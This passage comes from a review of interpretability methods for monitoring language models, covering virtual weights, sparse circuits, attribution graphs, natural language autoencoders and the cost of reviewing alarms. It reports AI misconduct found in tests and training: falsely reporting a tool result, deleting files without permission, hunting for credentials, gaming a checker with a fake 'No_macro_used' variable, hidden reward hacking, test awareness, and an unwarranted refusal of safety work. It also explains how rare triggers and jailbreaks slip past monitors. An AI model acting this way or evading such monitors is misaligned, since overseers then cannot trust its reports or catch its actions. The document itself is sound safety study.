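When Ameisen and colleagues sorted the connections of the game feature by TWERA, many more of them made sense. The other game feature and the frisbee feature stayed near the top, and many unrelated ones disappeared.

An invented example shows what else can disappear. Suppose the target is active on 1% of tokens, always with an activation of 2, and each source has an activation of 4 whenever it is active.

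| Source | Virtual weight | Share of the target's tokens on which the source is active | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cause | 0.1 | 50% | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| Interference | 0.4 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Rare trigger | 0.4 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0000016 | 0.00016 |
| Suppressor | −1.0 | None | 0 | 0 |

Both formulas remove the interference. They also rank the rare trigger near the bottom, although it supplies 1.6 of the target's activation of 2 whenever it is present. The suppressor scores the same as interference because it always switches the target off, so the two are never active together. For example, Haiku's features for familiar people suppress its "can't answer" features, and neither formula would reveal this connection if the suppression were complete. A jailbreak that works by suppressing refusal features would be just as hard to find.

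The cleaned weights therefore cover only the dataset, not all inputs. ERA is close to an average of the direct edges in the attribution graphs of every token in the dataset, so it is another way of pooling graphs, with far less computation. Like other pooling, it can miss connections that appear only in prompts outside the sample. If two features are never active together in 150 million tokens, the earlier rule of three divided by the sample size means they could still be active together on up to one token in 50 million. A service that handles ten million requests a day, with 500 tokens each, processes five billion tokens, so the pair could be active together up to 100 times a day. The true limit is higher, because neighbouring tokens aren't independent and attackers write text unlike the dataset.

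TWERA also changes the ranking of connections more than it should. Many connections with extremely small virtual weights rank highly because their features are often active together, so the ranking can depend more on the dataset than on the model's weights.

### Addition, the best case

Restricting the analysis to a small domain is another way to avoid interference. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99. They then looked at the plain virtual weights among the features active on at least ten of these prompts. Most of the connections were easy to interpret. Some features detect one of the two numbers, or its last digit. These feed lookup features for combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9, which feed features for the sum. A graph of 36 + 59 shows a feature for answers ending in 5 with input from "6 +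 9". In the virtual weights, such features also receive input from "7 + 8" and the other combinations whose sum ends in 5.

The researchers can also explain why lookup features have to exist. A feature's pre-activation f is a sum of its inputs, so if each of the two numbers contributes separately,

$$f(1{+}4) + f(2{+}3) = f(1{+}3) + f(2{+}4)$$

A feature that is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. The model needs an intermediate step. This argument uses no dataset and holds for every input, which is the goal of reading the weights directly.

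Addition is an unusually easy case, though. The 10,000 prompts include every possible case, whereas nobody can list every harmful request. Each feature's meaning is also easy to check by plotting the sums on which it is active. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled features when they relied on ordinary text examples. They mistook the "6 + 9" feature for one that detects sums ending in 5, because of the text that usually followed it. They expect this problem to be much worse for the many gradations of refusal.

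### What feeds Haiku's harmful-request features

The most relevant success for monitoring comes from Anthropic's companion study of Haiku. Its researchers started from a general feature for harmful requests and used TWERA to trace its connections backwards. Ameisen and colleagues report that its inputs were features for various specific categories of harm, including one for backdoors in the context of hacking. These input features were mostly active in ordinary documents, not only in conversations with an assistant, whereas the general feature was active mainly when a user made a harmful or inappropriate request. When the researchers traced the general feature's connections forwards, they found refusal features.

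The researchers checked this against attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused, and these were strongly connected to each other in the global weights. The two methods share a CLT, so an error in its features would affect both, but they use different data.

The researchers suggest that Haiku learned about many separate kinds of harm during its initial training on general text, and that later training as an assistant connected these to a general feature for harmful requests. As evidence, they note that CLTs trained only on general text had very few refusal features. If they are right, a list of the general feature's inputs would show which kinds of harm the later training connected, and a missing kind would suggest a gap. But a kind of harm could also be missing because the dataset had too few examples of it, because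 the connection runs through attention, or because the CLT has no feature for it. Confirming a gap would therefore require testing the model.

### Checking every connection in a one-layer model

None of these analyses shows directly that a suspicious virtual weight is useless. For that, researchers have to measure what the weight does to the model's predictions, which is practical only in a very small model. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters on English text and code. They fitted a transcoder with 4,096 features to its MLP layer, then wrote out every connection between inputs, features and outputs. The inputs are 4,096 possible tokens and 1,024 positions, or 5,120 in total, and the model has four attention heads:

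| Connection | Calculation | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to output tokens | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21 million |
| Inputs to features | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21 million |
| Features to output tokens | 4,096 × 4,096 | 17 million |
| Inputs to output tokens through attention | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 84 million |
| Inputs to features through attention | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 84 million |
| Pairs of inputs that determine attention | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 105 million |
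| Total | | About 331 million |

Because the model has only one layer, the list can include every route through attention. The model also has no normalisation, which in larger models scales each connection by a number that depends on the prompt. Reading weights is about as easy here as it can get, and the list still has over 100 times as many entries as the model has parameters.

Turner and colleagues scored the weights in two ways. *Effectiveness* estimates how much the model's output probabilities would shift if the weight were removed, whether for better or worse. For a weight w from a source with activation s to output token j, which has probability $p_j$, it is

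$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\left[s^2\, p_j\,(1 - p_j)\right]$$

A large weight can have low effectiveness if its output token is never plausible. Suppose two sources each have an activation of 1. A weight of 3 towards a token with a probability of 0.00001 has an effectiveness of about 0.000045. A weight of 0.5 towards a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.02, which is more than 400 times as much.

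*Helpfulness* is the average increase in the model's loss when the researchers remove the weight. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats. For the same kind of weight,

$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 - p_j\,(1 - e^{-sw})\right) + s\,w\;\mathbf{1}(j \text{ is correct})\right]$$

A positive value means that the weight improves the predictions. A negative value means that it makes them worse.

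### From "IN" to "utions"

The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to an output is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. The second term of the helpfulness formula is therefore always zero, and the first is negative for any positive weight, so this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output.

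Turner and colleagues say this is, as far as they know, the first demonstration of an interference weight in a trained transformer by its measured effect on the loss. The weight does little damage because other parts of the model push "utions" down. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, and the next few were also plausible continuations in capitals.

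A feature's largest weights are sometimes very helpful. The largest weights of a feature for Chinese text, for example, point to a Chinese full stop and to the pieces from which Chinese characters are built. But for a feature that responds to the ends of French and other European words, some of the largest weights point to Arabic script. Someone who looks only at size can't tell whether a feature's largest weights are helpful or misleading.

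Negative weights can matter most, as they do for a feature that responds to line breaks in computer code. Other whitespace characters have strong negative weights to this feature, so they need far more input through attention than line breaks do to activate it. The direct input from the token's position in the text and the input that arrives through attention almost cancel out, so the feature's largest positive inputs, which come from position, can misleadingly suggest that it responds to position. Sorting by effectiveness brought the negative weights to the top. Turner and colleagues calculate what would have happened without each weight, including whether an inactive feature would have become active, which ERA doesn't do.

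### The model stays dense

Turner and colleagues then measured how much of the list they could discard. Removing the least effective weights first gave these results on new text:

| Share of virtual weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

A loss increase of 0.01 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1% less probability on average, and 0.07 means about 7% less. These increases are small compared with the full model's loss of 3.38 nats. But removing 85% of the weights still leaves about 50 million. Removing 99% leaves about as many weights as the original model has parameters, and the model performs much worse.

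A better measure of importance probably wouldn't help much. Turner and colleagues measured helpfulness for a random sample of 7,765 weights, using a billion tokens. In a separate sample, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but in the middle of the range helpful and harmful weights were mixed together. The estimates for the whole model are:

| Weights to keep | Share | Approximate number |
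|---|---|---|
| Enough for 90% of the total helpfulness | 2.4% | 8 million |
| Enough for 99% of the total helpfulness | 13.6% | 45 million |
| All with a positive average helpfulness | 47.6% | 158 million |

Some of the weights in the last row may be positive only by chance, but tens of percent remain when the researchers count only clear cases. Even the first row has nearly three times as many weights as the original model has parameters. The estimates also treat each weight separately, but removing many at once can have effects that don't appear when weights are removed one at a time.

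Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference is necessary but not sufficient for reading global circuits. They suspect that tokens and individual features are the wrong units. If the model works with broader categories, such as languages or parts of speech, one connection between categories could replace thousands between tokens. The transcoder may also contribute to the problem, since some of its features still have several meanings. But the "utions" weight joins an input token to an output token without any learned feature in between, so a better transcoder alone wouldn't remove that kind of interference.

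Averaging also creates a problem for safety teams, because a connection that matters only for a secret trigger phrase contributes almost nothing to an average over half a billion tokens. It would score as ineffective and be removed with the first 70% of connections, barely changing the loss. Such filters make a model's everyday behaviour easier to read, but they can remove the exceptions an attacker looks for.

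### Training for fewer connections

Another approach prevents the unnecessary connections instead of removing them later. In a sparsely connected CLT, each feature can receive input from only a few earlier ones. A mask learned during training sets most virtual weights to exactly zero, while the transcoder still has to reproduce the model's activations. In principle, the mask can keep strong negative connections, which ERA misses.

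The available results are early. On Pythia-70m, an open model with six layers and 70 million parameters, a CLT with a median of about 100 connections per feature had many features and connections that seemed to make sense. But reconstruction was poor, and many features never became active. Ordinary CLTs showed similar problems in a test, so sparse connections may not be the main cause. Feature splitting is also a problem. If the CLT has learned only separate features for elephants, lizards and cats, a later feature that responds to any animal needs hundreds of connections instead of one. The sparse CLT also takes its attention patterns from the original model, so it can't explain them. The researcher who ran the experiment doubted that it gave much more insight than the largest virtual weights of standard dictionaries.

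Researchers can also make the model itself sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron has only a few connections, so the model can't easily spread a concept over many neurons.

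The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still perform it with everything else held at its average value. These parts were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. The quotation-mark task needed only nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, and an attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type.

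These components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so someone reading the weights would have to sort through 32 others, which seems manageable. But the researchers used examples of the task to find the nine. They are optimistic that a person could find them without examples, as a monitor for unknown attacks would have to. Interpreting each of the three circuits they studied took about a day by hand.

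One of those circuits does show how reading a mechanism can reveal an unexpected failure. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. Both this model and ordinary models of similar ability failed on them. The linear mean probe missed attacks in very long prompts for the same reason. If engineers understood a detector's mechanism this well, they could predict such a failure before an attacker found it.

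*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers each have their own explanation. The tests used one of OpenAI's sparse models, a matching sparse and dense pair trained on short stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model, for comparison. A large fraction of the weights in the dense models did not have such explanations.

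OpenAI's researchers have not managed to scale these sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They also consider sparse models so inefficient that they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models that companies deploy. Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori in which small, readable circuits did not always reflect what the sparse model computed.

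To explain an existing model, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before each attention and MLP layer. The sparse model learns to work even when some layers come from the original. An explanation of the sparse model might then apply to the original too, but the results are preliminary. The sparse model could also differ from the original on unusual inputs, as a CLT can.

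### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition works on the original model's weights, without building a substitute. Turner and colleagues describe the first method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, as splitting the weights into components with three aims. The components should add up to the original weights, only a few should be active on any input, and each should be as simple as possible. A newer method, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, uses components that each read one pattern from the activations and write one pattern back:

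$$W \approx \sum_{c} u_c\, v_c^{\top}$$

Here W is one of the model's weight matrices, $v_c$ is the pattern that component c reads, and $u_c$ is the pattern it writes. The method estimates which components matter on an input by removing random amounts of the others and checking whether the output changes. It is more robust than the original method and works on larger models. Later work extended it to small transformers, including GPT-2.

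Parameter decomposition could work better than transcoders for rare triggers. A transcoder may have no feature for a trigger that was absent from its training text, which leaves that part of the computation in the transcoder's errors. The components of a parameter decomposition have to add up to all of the model's weights, so they must include the weights behind the trigger. But the weights are divided according to which components are active on training examples, so nothing in the method pushes an unseen trigger into a separate component. Components also have virtual weights between them, and Turner and colleagues expect these to include similar kinds of interference.

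### What a monitor could use

A linear probe reads the activations the way a feature's encoder does, so an engineer can calculate virtual weights into the probe by taking the inner product of each earlier feature's summed decoders with the probe's weights. For a CLT with 30 million features, that takes about as many multiplications as running the full CLT on a single token. Calculating the weights between all pairs of features would produce about 450 trillion weights and fill 900 terabytes, so it makes sense to calculate only those into the probe.

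The result is a list of everything in the CLT that can directly raise or lower the score. For McKenzie and colleagues' probe, the strongest inputs might have included a feature for the misleading word "emergency", in which case they would have known what to test.

The list could also expose gaps in the training data. The engineer would check how often each of the strongest inputs was active in the examples used to train the probe. If a feature for fire drills raises the score of a probe for high-stakes requests, and no training example mentions fire drills, the probe could not have learned that they are harmless. The engineer could write some examples, measure the false alarms and retrain the probe. Strong negative inputs are worth checking too, because an attacker could use them to hide a harmful request. Plain virtual weights are more useful here than ERA or TWERA, which would give low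 scores to combinations that rarely occur in the dataset. But the plain weights contain more interference, so the engineer would have to test each suspected problem by running the model.

None of the studies in this section tried this on a monitor, and a simpler method could find many of the same problems. An engineer can run the probe on millions of varied texts and read the ones with unexpectedly high scores. This needs no transcoder and includes the effects of attention. Reading the weights would help most with features that are rare in the available texts, but those features also have the least reliable labels, because people and models label features by the texts that activate them. The calculation is also exact only for probes that read the activations linearly. The attention probes in the Gemini study first pass the activations through a small MLP, so the effect of each feature depends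 on which others are active.

Even a perfect list can't replace the monitor, because the list is the same for a historian's question about wartime bombing and for a request to build a bomb. The two requests produce different activations, and only a detector that runs on each request can measure those.

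## What can a detailed explanation add after a monitor raises an alarm?

After a probe flags a request, an analyst can look at which features were active, trace how the model reached its answer, and test the explanation by changing the activations. This takes too long to do for every request but may be practical for a small share of them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports how the company tested the model, which it released only to selected partners. It describes this division of labour on training transcripts, not user traffic. The researchers chose SAE features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking, regularly sampled transcripts, and recorded each feature's highest activation. They flagged a transcript if that value was in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered out the uninteresting groups, and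 people reviewed the most concerning ones.

A top-1% threshold flags about one transcript in 100 for each feature, regardless of how many transcripts contain misconduct. With 20 independent features, about 18% of transcripts would exceed at least one threshold, so the results depend heavily on how the flagged transcripts are filtered.

Detailed analysis can help a developer decide whether an alarm is real, find out why a detector misfires, and discover behaviour that no detector covers.

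### Is the alarm real?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case where a graph changed the explanation of a suspicious result. The researchers gave the model a maths problem with the answer 491 and a tool rigged to return 492, but the model claimed the tool had returned 491. Features for deception were active, so the researchers wanted to know whether the model had intended to deceive.

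The attribution graph suggested a more innocent cause. The model worked out 491 while reading the question. When it reported the result, it attended to both that earlier answer and the tool's output, but the earlier answer had more influence. The deception features became active after the model wrote 491, which suggests that it registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned it. The alarm was still correct because the report was false, even though the graph changed the diagnosis. Anthropic reports no intervention, such as suppressing the features for the earlier answer to see whether the model would then report 492.

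A second graph helped explain why Opus 4.6 kept writing 48 as the answer to a geometry problem after repeatedly calculating 24. It traced the answer to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model read the problem. Here too the card reports no intervention, but the training records provided separate evidence, showing that training had mistakenly rewarded 48 on this problem.

The Mythos Preview researchers took internal coding sessions in which an earlier version of the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. They cut each session off just before the destructive action, then strengthened or weakened certain representations as the model continued. Strengthening representations of calm made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Strengthening representations of frustration had the opposite effect.

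One result shows that a feature's label may not reveal the model's intentions. In another session, the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials while a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Weakening this feature reduced the searching, as its label suggests, but so did strengthening it, because the model then refused to continue. An active "unsafe code" feature could therefore reflect the model's caution as well as the risky action.

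All of these cases come from tests, training or internal use, and the researchers analysed them afterwards. No developer appears to have reported running attribution graphs on live traffic. The monitoring systems described by OpenAI and Google DeepMind send alarms to language models instead.

### Why did the detector misfire?

In the Mythos Preview monitoring, features were often active for uninteresting reasons, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story with a deceptive character. Anthropic filtered these cases out. A company with a trained probe could also label such cases harmless and add them to the probe's training data. If a tenth of 70,000 daily false alarms had the same cause, fixing it would remove 7,000 alarms a day.

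To explain a false alarm, the analyst would trace the probe's score. A linear probe, like a feature, can be the endpoint of a graph. If a historian's question about wartime bombing raised the alarm, a graph of the score would show which features were responsible, whereas a graph of the answer would explain what the model wrote. The two Opus 4.6 graphs explain outputs, so they don't test this use. Deleting words is faster and should be tried first, since that is how McKenzie and colleagues discovered their probe's reliance on "emergency". A graph is most useful when no single word explains the score.

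A model can wrongly refuse requests in a similar way. Opus 4.6 refused to help a safety researcher disguise test prompts so that a model wouldn't recognise them, claiming that this would undermine safety evaluations. Anthropic suspected that this odd explanation was a cover story. However, features for harmful and deceptive requests were already active on the user's text before the model replied, and no further signs of concealment appeared when it gave its reasons. The model had probably misjudged the request. Anthropic didn't confirm this by suppressing the features, but noticed that such refusals often followed wording that is also common in jailbreaks, such as a user justifying a request in advance. Harmless requests with that wording would be useful training examples.

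### Behaviour that no detector covers

Features can reveal only the concepts that researchers choose to monitor. For Mythos Preview, the researchers added features to their list that they had noticed while studying individual transcripts. Slow analysis of a few cases therefore gave them new detectors that take little compute to run, but only after they had noticed that something was wrong.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a method that doesn't need a list of concepts. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes the activations at one token in ordinary words. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activations in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description. The reconstructor, which keeps only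 the earlier layers, reads the description and tries to recreate the activations. Training minimises the average error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(h)} \left[ \left\| h - AR(z) \right\|^2 \right]$$

where h is the activations, z is a description sampled from the verbaliser AV, and AR(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns from the error directly. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

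This formula does not require the description to be readable, so the two models could develop a private code. To reduce that risk, both are first trained on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and a penalty limits how far the verbaliser drifts during later training. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which is evidence against a code. The reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, so the descriptions leave out a substantial part.

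An NLA helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a late-night message that mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions already mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the reply was still in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language, and they then found such data.

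They also tested NLAs on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents with an NLA could discover the cause of the model's odd behaviours without access to the training data, while SAE features did not reliably help. However, an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned some of these behaviours but never the scoring system behind them.

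### Does the model know that it is being tested?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. To check whether Opus 4.6 recognised tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to it on 16 evaluations. They picked 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as showing test awareness if the NLA's description of any of them mentioned a test. By this measure, more than 5% of responses showed test awareness on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its text.

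The 5% cutoff comes from a comparison with ordinary coding sessions, where the method flagged 2 of 50, both conversations about designing evaluations. With such a small sample, the true rate could be from under 1% to about 14%. Checking 50 descriptions for each response also gives many chances for a mistake. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, and the errors were independent, the method would flag about 5% of responses. Better evidence for the measure is that it changed as expected, rising when the researchers strengthened the model's representation of being tested, falling when they weakened it, and staying equal or lower on more realistic versions of the prompts.

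The method can also miss test awareness. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected less awareness than the model expressed in its text, apparently because the 50 tokens seldom included the relevant passage. Anthropic also tried a probe for test awareness on Mythos Preview, and the probe's scores correlated only weakly with judgements based on the verbaliser.

Other interventions tested whether this awareness affects behaviour. When Anthropic weakened one representation of being tested in Opus 4.6, the model cooperated with misuse more often in automated audits, but blackmail and sabotage stayed close to zero in separate tests. This could mean the model behaves worse when it thinks a situation is real. But suspecting a test may also be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case the change would be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. Results for Mythos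 Preview were similar.

### Checking a description

The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean royal records, the NLA named a historical source that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. A reader can check claims about a text's content against the text, but can't check claims about what the model suspects or intends that way.

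Researchers can test those claims by editing the description. They run the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and add the difference between the results to the model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a half-finished rhyme, along with matching changes. Opus 4.6 then switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

This kind of test matters for a case from Mythos Preview's training, in which the model used macros although the task forbade them and added an unused variable named "No_macro_used=True". NLA descriptions mentioned tricking a checker, but Anthropic didn't test whether this reasoning influenced the model. A related experiment on Opus 4.6 did test for such influence. The user asked for an odd number while the system prompt rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. Editing the descriptions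 to say that even numbers were penalised increased odd answers more effectively than a random change to the activations. This supports the idea that reasoning described by NLAs can influence a model's answers, but the task was artificial, the model was different, and the behaviour didn't appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

### Concepts a model is ready to express

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces the "Jacobian lens", another way to read activations. The lens measures how activations affect later outputs, averaged over many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). This identifies concepts the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so in a given answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace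 in language models* (2026) compares these representations to the small part of human brain activity that people can describe and use for deliberate reasoning.

Preventing Claude from using these representations reportedly left its conversation normal but impaired more complex reasoning, so they affect what the model does. They play little part in fluent writing or recalling simple facts, so the lens might miss a harmful answer that the model produces mostly from memory.

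| | Attribution graph | Natural language autoencoder | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it explains | How tokens and features contributed to one output | What the activations at one token represent | Which concepts the model is ready to express |
| Computation | A backward pass for each node traced, plus the transcoders | About 500 generated tokens per description | About one matrix multiplication per token, if the averages are stored |
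| How to check it | Change features in the original model | Compare claims with the text, or edit the description and change the activations | Change the representation and observe the output |
| Main weakness | Frozen attention and error nodes | Invented details, and no account of how the representation arose | Little coverage of routine processing |

The methods work well together. In the rigged-tool case, NLA descriptions suggested that the model had calculated its answer in advance, and the graph supported this by showing the path from that early answer to the output.

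### A day's alarms

In the earlier example with ten million requests, the probe raises about 71,000 alarms a day, of which 914 are genuine. Suppose that ten reviewers work eight hours each, and that generating a graph takes five seconds, in line with the few seconds that Neuronpedia gives. The other figures also come from earlier sections:

| Task | Per alarm | All 71,000 alarms | Ten reviewers in one day |
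|---|---|---|---|
| Generate one graph | 5 seconds of machine time | 99 machine hours | |
| Label a small graph with a language model | 5 cents | $3,550 | |
| Read the request | 1 minute | 1,180 hours | 4,800 alarms |
| Read and interpret one graph | 1 hour | 71,000 hours | 80 alarms |

Four or five machines could generate all the graphs, assuming short prompts and one graph per request, but the team could read only about one in 890. If the reviewers picked alarms at random, the 80 graphs they read each day would include about one genuine attack. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of their graphs, and at that rate the team would get 20 useful explanations a day.

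The team would do better to read the requests first, group similar alarms, and trace one or two from each group. A second classifier also helps. At the flag rate of Anthropic's cascade, there would be 5,000 alarms, of which the reviewers could trace 1.6%.

One NLA description per alarm would require about 36 million generated tokens a day, which is manageable for a service that processes five billion tokens a day. Fifty descriptions per alarm would require 1.8 billion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so for long agent tasks an analyst has to choose which tokens to describe.

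### Attacks that raise no alarm

The main objection to this division of labour is that analysts who study only flagged cases never see what the monitor misses. Better explanations of its alarms could create false confidence, because the analysts would understand only the cases that the monitor had already caught.

A company can also audit a random sample of unflagged requests, as OpenAI does with its internal traffic, but this takes a lot of reviewing time when attacks are rare. In the example, about one unflagged request in 115,000 is an attack. The sample would need about 346,000 requests to have a 95% chance of including at least one attack. Reading these at one minute each would take nearly 5,800 hours, and interpreting a graph for each would take one person about 170 years of full-time work. If the ten reviewers spent all their time on graphs of random unflagged requests, they would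 see a missed attack about once every four years, and they would still have to recognise it.

Sampling more heavily just below the alarm threshold would help if many missed attacks have fairly high scores. If half of them were in the top 1% of unflagged requests by score, one in 2,300 requests in that group would be an attack. The heavier sampling still wouldn't find attacks with low scores, so the company would also need some purely random sampling.

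The reviewer of a random sample can also miss things. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. Researchers read the transcripts it flagged and found no explicit cases. Even if the checker were perfect, up to 0.3% of such transcripts could contain the behaviour. Anthropic also acknowledges that the checker could easily miss subtle underperformance if the model never mentioned it. An NLA could examine the same sample for intentions that the model doesn't put into words, though the details it invents would add false alarms.

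Random audits are more practical when the behaviour is less rare. During Opus 4.6's training, one group of test-awareness features was active for a genuine reason on about one transcript in 1,000. A random sample of 3,000 transcripts would have a 95% chance of including at least one such case, and a language model could screen the sample before people read the most suspicious transcripts.
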